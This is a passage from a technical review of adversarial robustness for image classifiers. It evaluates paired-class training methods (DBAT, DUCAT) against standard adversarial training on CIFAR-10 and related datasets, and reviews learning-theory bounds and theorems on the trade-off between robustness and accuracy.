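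The results also vary widely by type of damage, which the average does not show. With reduced contrast, the adversarially trained network's accuracy is 43.30% and DBAT's is 80.84%. With fog, the figures are 60.22% and 88.53%. With Gaussian noise, which adds a random change to each colour value, DBAT loses 11.2 points of its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained network loses only 5.6. These results are useful to someone who expects bad weather or poor cameras. However, Levi and Kontorovich give no corruption results for a normally trained network, so DBAT may only be avoiding a loss of accuracy on fog and low contrast that ordinary adversarial training causes.

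The corruptions do not depend on the network, so they provide little evidence about worst-case accuracy within a perturbation budget. Transferred attacks provide somewhat more, because they simulate an attacker who cannot see the parameters. DBAT again starts with higher accuracy than adversarial training and loses more. Adversarial images computed on a normal network lower its accuracy by 8 points, compared with less than one point for adversarial training. If the attacker trains a separate copy of the defended network, the drop is about 26 points for DBAT and 17 for adversarial training.

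The $L_1$ and $L_2$ results do concern worst-case robustness, but under different budgets from the one used in training. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by 0.5 or all 3,072 by about 2.3/255 each. DBAT's 12.68-point lead under $L_2$ would be impressive if it held against stronger attacks, but it was measured with PGD. Under the usual $L_\infty$ budget, DBAT's accuracy is 14.5 points lower against AutoAttack than against PGD. A similar drop under $L_2$ would erase the lead.

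The $L_2$ attack was also still improving with more steps. Between 80 and 100 steps, DBAT's accuracy fell by another point and adversarial training's by 0.8. Wang and colleagues did use AutoAttack with an $L_2$ budget, and found 66.58% accuracy for adversarial training with DUCAT against 58.18% without it. But their attack ignored the mapping rule, so the paired class may have trapped it as it did under $L_\infty$.

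The DeepFool results are less informative because the attack stops soon after crossing the nearest boundary. DBAT was twice as accurate under DeepFool as under AutoAttack, so DeepFool clearly missed many harmful images.

### Generated images and larger networks

Larger networks and more training images have raised robust accuracy without changing the labels, but the comparisons so far leave them out. Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than standard models, as Bunzel's comparison showed, but they now reach considerably higher robust accuracy for the same loss of clean accuracy.

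RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tracks the best known robust accuracy and has more than 120 models. It treats AutoAttack and attacks tailored to one defence as complementary. A 2019 network in its collection, trained with extra unlabeled images, has 59.53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. By 2021 the leading networks included one with 91.10% clean and 65.87% robust accuracy, and another, trained with a million generated images, with 88.50% clean and 64.58% robust accuracy.

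Generated images usually come from a diffusion model, which learns to produce new pictures resembling its training set. A normally trained classifier then labels the new pictures, and adversarial training uses them alongside the original ones. Wang and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computing time. They estimate that training the diffusion model takes up to 30 hours on a data-centre graphics card, while ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 takes about four hours on a consumer card. For standard datasets, though, other researchers can download the generated images.

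In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with DUCAT on a million images that Zekai Wang and a different group had published in 2023. They compared it with that group's network, which has one label per class.

| WRN-28-10 with a million generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| One label per class | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| DUCAT | 92.60% | 62.74% |

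DUCAT needed only 130 epochs of training instead of at least 400, and no weight averaging. But the 62.74% comes from AutoAttack without the mapping rule and predates the 2026 attack, which was not run on this network. If its robust accuracy fell by half, as it did for the smaller network without generated images, about 31% would remain. The extra data might also make the network truly more robust, so only a new test could show how much accuracy it would keep.

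One result with ordinary labels challenges DBAT's main advantage. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, a compilation of published results, lists a mixed classifier with 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% accuracy under AutoAttack. This classifier blends the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, a more refined version of the random choice above. It beats DBAT slightly on clean accuracy and by 28 points on robust accuracy.

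Such compilations need some care, because the same list reports more than 82% for networks with random components, although AutoAttack's standard version is meant for networks without them. The comparison with DBAT is also uneven, because DBAT used no additional images and a single network that fits on a consumer graphics card. The comparison still shows that a classifier can reach 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 without separate adversarial classes, even with much higher robustness than DBAT's. Levi and Kontorovich did not test whether DBAT would benefit as much from generated images or a larger network.

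## What theory says about splitting classes

Levi and Kontorovich argue on theoretical grounds that separate adversarial classes might help DBAT, their hard-label method, because two simple regions can be easier to learn than one complicated one. Other theorems set limits on robustness that no choice of labels can remove.

### Two simple regions instead of a complex one

The argument relies on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of yes/no classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane can divide three points in all eight ways, as long as the points aren't in a row. Lines can't divide any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. A more flexible family can also fit accidental patterns, so it needs more training data before its training error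 reliably indicates its error on new data.

Suppose a developer trains one yes/no classifier for each of $k$ classes ("cat or not", "dog or not"), all from a family with VC dimension $V$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of them satisfies

$$\text{error on new data} - \text{training error} \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{V + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $c$ is a fixed constant. Now suppose that each class region is the union of two simpler regions, from a family with VC dimension $V/2$. If the developer learns these $2k$ regions separately, the right-hand side becomes

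$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{V/2 + \log(2k/\delta)}{n}}$$

The table compares the two bounds for $V = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 50{,}000$, the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

| | One region per class | Two regions per class |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no classifiers | 10 | 20 |
| VC dimension of each | 1,000 | 500 |
| Logarithmic term | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Bound, without the constant $c$ | 0.142 | 0.101 |

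Doubling the number of classifiers adds only 0.7 to the logarithmic term, while halving the VC dimension removes 500. With two regions per class, about 25,000 examples would give the same bound as 50,000 examples with one region per class.

Half-spaces are one case where unions are this much more complex than their parts. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and in $d$ dimensions the family of half-spaces has VC dimension $d+1$. Unions of two half-spaces have VC dimension at least $2d$. To prove this, we can put one point on each positive axis and one on each negative axis, and show that a union can pick out any subset of these $2d$ points. One half-space can pick out any subset of the positive points without including a negative one, and the other can do the reverse. In 500 dimensions, the VC dimension is 501 for a half-space and at least 1,000 for a union of two, much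 like the numbers in the table.

Levi and Kontorovich's proof fails because it uses only half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin. In a plane, unions of two such half-spaces have VC dimension 2, not 4. The proof works if the boundary can lie anywhere.

### Assumptions behind the bound

Levi and Kontorovich call this a plausibility argument and acknowledge that it rests on idealized assumptions:

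- Each class region splits into two simpler parts.
- The attacker chooses a method of altering images before seeing any data, so the altered images are independent samples from one fixed distribution. In DBAT, the attack instead changes with the network at every training step.
- The loss is ordinary error, which counts mistakes on sampled images. Robust accuracy depends on the worst image within the perturbation budget.

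Even if all three assumptions held, the bound would cover accuracy on images from one fixed attack, not accuracy under the strongest attack.

The bound also applies to each region separately, while the final prediction depends on both regions of a pair. If the merged "cat" region is wrong about an image, at least one of its two parts must be wrong. The merged error can therefore be as large as the sum of the two errors. In the example, the guarantee becomes 2 × 0.101, or about 0.20, which is worse than the 0.142 for learning the whole region at once. The sum is pessimistic because confusing "cat" with "altered cat" does no harm after mapping, but the two bounds alone do not show that splitting the classes reduces the merged classifier's error.

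DBAT uses the same 34-layer network with a wider last layer, so its network doesn't come from a simpler family and can still draw very complicated boundaries. Splitting the classes helps only if training then settles on simpler boundaries. The bound is also far too loose for networks of this size. If the VC dimension of DBAT's CIFAR-100 network were close to its parameter count of about 49 million, the bound without its constant would fall from about 31 to 22, still far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

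Levi and Kontorovich therefore repeat the argument with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family can fit random labels on a given set of examples. It can be much smaller than the VC dimension suggests when the data are concentrated in a small part of the space. If a simple family has Rademacher complexity $R$, their bound for unions of $\ell$ regions grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ell}\,R$. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the comparison is

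$$R + \sqrt{\frac{\log(\ell k)}{n}} \quad\text{with splitting,} \qquad \sqrt{\ell}\,R + \sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}} \quad\text{without.}$$

For $R = 0.1$, $\ell = 2$, $k = 10$ and $n = 50{,}000$, these come to 0.108 and 0.148. This version has the same problem with merging. Also, $\sqrt{\ell}\,R$ is only an upper bound on the complexity of the unions, so learning each union directly may be easier than the comparison suggests.

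### Whether altered images form their own distribution

The case for separate classes also depends on the empirical claim that the altered images of a class differ enough from the originals to count as another class. This is plausible for a fixed attack on a fixed network, and the statistical test by Grosse and colleagues could usually detect such a difference. But a different attack or network produces a different distribution of altered images, and a robust classifier has to classify every permitted image correctly, whatever produced it.

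Wang and colleagues' main evidence is that up to 40% of altered CIFAR-10 test images fool the networks from all four adversarial training methods they compared. Each network failed on 46% to 48% of altered images. If these failures were independent, only about 5% of the images would fool all four networks, so the same images are hard for every method.

They also generated altered images on one robust network and tried them on the other three. Whether an image fooled the first network usually predicted whether it fooled the others, so the outcome depends little on the particular network.

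However, all four networks had the same architecture and learned from the same training images, so they may share weaknesses unrelated to the labels. Images that all four misclassify even without an attack could also account for up to 16.6 of the 40 percentage points, because the most accurate network misclassifies 16.6% of unaltered test images.

A later paper by two members of the same group gives some evidence against separate distributions. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) measured how much an attack changes a network's logits. In a normally trained network, the logits changed more on images where the attack succeeded than on images that withstood it, as one would expect. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, they changed less on the images where the attack succeeded. Such small changes are hard to reconcile with the idea that these images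 belong to a class of their own.

Wang and Liu blame the position of the decision boundary and argue that training has pushed too hard for identical outputs on these images. Their method keeps the original labels and encourages the logits to change in proportion to the alteration, so an image with half the alteration gets logits about halfway between those of the original and the fully altered image.

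A simpler explanation for their measurement, though, may be that failing images start closer to the boundary. If "cat" leads by only 0.5 on the original image, reducing that lead by 0.6 is enough for the attack to succeed, while an image with a lead of 5 can withstand a reduction of 2. If this explanation is right, the small change in logits does not show that the network has learned the failing images too well.

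Other researchers attribute hard images to features that adversarial training fails to learn or later discards. Zhou and Pei analyse a model in which each class has two useful features, with 60% of images showing both and 40% showing only one. Once the network has learned one feature, learning the second would help with images that show only the second, but it would also give an attacker another feature to disturb in images that show both. With the example values in their paper, learning the second feature raises the robust training error by about 0.15, so adversarial training does not learn it, and the network keeps failing on images that show only that feature.

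*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) studies features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. It found that a network relies on these features increasingly until its robust accuracy peaks, then relies on them less. In one run, the peak came at epoch 108 of 200. Wheels help tell a car from a cat, but they also raise the score for "truck", which a hard label penalizes. Softer labels that give "truck" some weight help preserve the shared features. DUCAT's two-hot labels would not do this, because they give no weight to other natural classes.

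A fourth explanation is that the useful signal in some images is smaller than the perturbation budget. In the model from *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), adding more such images to the training set raises clean accuracy on hard test images but lowers robust accuracy on them. Giving adversarial examples separate labels cannot restore the signal in these images once an attacker has erased it.

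### One answer per image

After the mapping rule merges each pair of classes, a paired-class network is an ordinary classifier that gives one of $C$ answers for every image. Any limit that holds for all such classifiers therefore also holds for DBAT and DUCAT. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) reviews such limits, which do not depend on the network's architecture.

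The simplest limit is that splitting classes doesn't help when an attacker can reach the same image from two classes. Suppose the attacker can turn both a certain cat picture and a certain dog picture into the image $z$. If the classifier answers "cat" for $z$, the attacker succeeds with the dog picture, and if it answers "dog", the attacker succeeds with the cat picture. With extra labels, the network could answer "altered cat" or "altered dog", but the mapping rule turns these back into "cat" and "dog", so the attacker still succeeds with one of the two pictures.

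Under the $L_\infty$ limit, an attacker can turn two pictures into the same image exactly when none of their corresponding colour values differ by more than $2\epsilon$. The image halfway between them is then within $\epsilon$ of both. For $\epsilon = 8/255$, the largest allowed difference is 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

A classifier that randomizes its answers can spread its errors across pictures but can't avoid them. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) represents the two-class problem as a graph that connects two pictures from different classes whenever an attacker could turn both into the same image. For each connected pair, the probabilities of a correct answer under attack add up to at most 1. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends this to more classes and uses linear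 programming to compute the lowest possible error for a finite dataset. If an attacker can turn three pictures, each from a different class, into the same image, no classifier can average more than one-third accuracy on them under attack.

### The trade-off theorem of Tsipras and colleagues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification task in which high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy. The task has two equally likely classes, + and −. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the class with probability $p$, for example 0.95. It also has $d$ weak features, which are mostly noise, each with mean $\eta$ for class + and $-\eta$ for class −.

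A classifier that averages the weak features is more than 99% accurate once $\eta$ reaches $3/\sqrt{d}$. But an attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ can give the weak features of a + input exactly the distribution they have in class −. With 3,072 weak features, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, the classifier reaches this accuracy at an $\eta$ of about 0.054, and the attacker needs to shift each weak feature by about 0.11. A shift of that size is too small to reverse the strong feature, which is either 1 or −1.

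After this attack, a + input usually has a strong feature that indicates + and weak features that indicate −. An unaltered − input with a misleading strong feature looks the same. Let $u$ be the probability that the classifier answers + for such inputs, and let $v$ be the probability that it answers + when both kinds of feature indicate −. Then

$$\text{accuracy on attacked + inputs} = p\,u + (1-p)\,v$$

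$$\text{error on unaltered − inputs} = (1-p)\,u + p\,v$$

The accuracy in the first line is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the error in the second. The same holds with the classes swapped, so robust accuracy is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the overall clean error. For $p = 0.95$ this factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The limit comes from the task itself, so more training data would not raise it.

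Levi and Kontorovich accept that such a trade-off is usually unavoidable when an altered image keeps its original label, but suggest that separate classes may avoid it. Separate classes can't avoid it in this task, because the proof doesn't use the training labels. A paired-class network could learn to label the ambiguous inputs "altered +". After its predictions are mapped back, it would be right on 95% of attacked inputs but wrong on the 5% of unaltered inputs whose strong feature is misleading. An ordinary classifier that uses only the strong feature is also right on 95% of attacked inputs and 95% of unaltered ones.

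### Images that swap sides

In Levi and Kontorovich's conceptual drawing of DBAT, clean images of cats and dogs lie close to the boundary between the two classes. The attack moves cat images to the dogs' side and dog images to the cats' side. Ordinary adversarial training then has to draw a winding boundary around all the images, while DBAT can draw four simple regions.

The drawing works only if the altered cat pictures fall in gaps between the clean dog pictures. If an attack could move a cat picture exactly onto a clean dog picture, that one image would need two different answers. The same problem can arise even if the attack can't move the cat picture that far. If a cat picture and a dog picture lie opposite each other across the boundary and the attack can push each over it, both can reach the same point on the boundary, and the classifier must get one of them wrong.

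The same problem seems to affect the synthetic experiment that illustrates the idea. Levi and Kontorovich generated two round clusters of points in a plane, separated by a vertical line, and let the attacker move points far enough for some to cross it. DBAT learned smoother boundaries than ordinary adversarial training. But if the clusters lie at about the same height, as the vertical line suggests, the attacker can move points from opposite clusters to the same spot on the line. No classifier could then withstand every permitted attack.

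Levi and Kontorovich cite their SVHN measurements as evidence that real images can swap sides, since most images lay very close to a normally trained network's boundary. But the measurements give the distance to one network's boundary, which may be poorly placed, rather than the distance to images of another class.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes. For each dataset, they searched for the two closest images with different labels, using the $L_\infty$ distance on colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

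| Dataset | Usual budget $\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In every dataset, the closest images from different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 54 out of 255 in some colour value, and an attack could turn both into the same image only if they differed by at most 16 in every colour value. The SVHN training figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with broader classes, also has a few duplicates and very noisy images.

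An altered SVHN image can therefore cross a network's boundary without reaching any point that an altered image of another class in the dataset could reach. DBAT's four regions are possible for such images, but so is a better-placed ordinary boundary.

Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever different classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker's budget is below $r$. The classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. After an attack, a cat image is still less than $r$ from the set of all cats and more than $r$ from every dog. The task that Tsipras and colleagues analyze does not meet this condition, because its noisy features make the classes overlap. Their theorem also assumes a budget of at least $2\eta$, which is large enough to reverse the weak features, while typical budgets are far smaller than the distances between real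 images.

The proof assumes that the classifier is built using the position of every possible cat and dog image. A developer has only a finite sample, and a cat and a dog outside it could be much closer together than any in it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on new data, but they show that these datasets don't require a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets.

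### Where an advantage could come from

On separated data, a perfect classifier with $C$ classes already exists, so paired classes cannot make a better one possible. They could still help optimisation, by making a good classifier easier to find during training, or generalisation, by helping the network do better on new images.

A third possibility is that the usual networks are too simple to be both accurate and robust. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) attributes this view to Nakkiran. The wider output layer of a paired-class network adds a little flexibility, as its maxout form shows. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues doubt that simplicity is the main problem, because deep networks are flexible enough to fit random labels perfectly.

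Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that the problem is poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% under ten-step PGD, but only 83.5% and 43.5% of test images. Training had therefore found a network that was accurate and fairly robust on the images it had seen, but much less so on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap. With TRADES on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%, without changing the labels.

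Generalisation can also be the harder problem in theory. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks where a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm can reach perfect clean accuracy by learning from data. Yet every learning algorithm, including any that uses paired classes, averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family. A method could still do well on the particular tasks that matter in practice.

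Raghunathan and colleagues explain how training on correctly labeled altered examples can increase the error on ordinary ones. They use linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. When several sets of weights fit the training data, training selects the set with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose a model has two inputs, the first with a true weight of 1 and a variance of 1, and the second with a true weight of 0.1 and a variance of 10. The ordinary training data contain no information about either weight. The developer then adds one example in which both inputs equal 1 and the correct answer is 1.1.

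| Training data | First weight | Second weight | Mean squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| With the extra example | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2.23 |

Adding the extra example doubles the error, even though the example is correct. The model divides the answer equally between the two weights, which makes the second weight much too large. Mistakes in that weight cause large errors because its input varies so much. With enough varied examples, the model would learn the true weights and the problem would disappear.

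This suggests how separate labels could protect clean accuracy. If the extra example had its own output with its own weights, the original output would stay at (0, 0) and its error at 1.10. DBAT similarly gives altered images their own outputs, so fitting them should disturb the natural classes less. The protection can only be partial, because both kinds of output share all the earlier layers of the network. Separate outputs also don't ensure that the adversarial classes generalise to new attacks, which fits DBAT's high clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. Neither Levi and Kontorovich nor Raghunathan and colleagues tested this explanation.

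If limited data cause the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. But Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were more data. Both patterns could be part of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attacks, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero.

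More data can also help without new labels. In robust self-training, a normally trained network labels a large set of unlabeled images, and a second network then trains on both the original and altered versions of those images. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in their linear setting, with unlimited unlabeled data, this never increases the clean error and makes the robust error equal to the clean error. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training with 500,000 extra images raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 from 87.3% to 91.8% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%.

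Levi and Kontorovich do not report DBAT's accuracy on its training images, which would help distinguish the two kinds of advantage. If separate labels improve generalisation, the gap between training and test accuracy should be smaller than for a network trained on the same clean and altered images with ordinary labels. If they mainly make optimisation easier, DBAT should fit its training images better, and the gap could stay the same.
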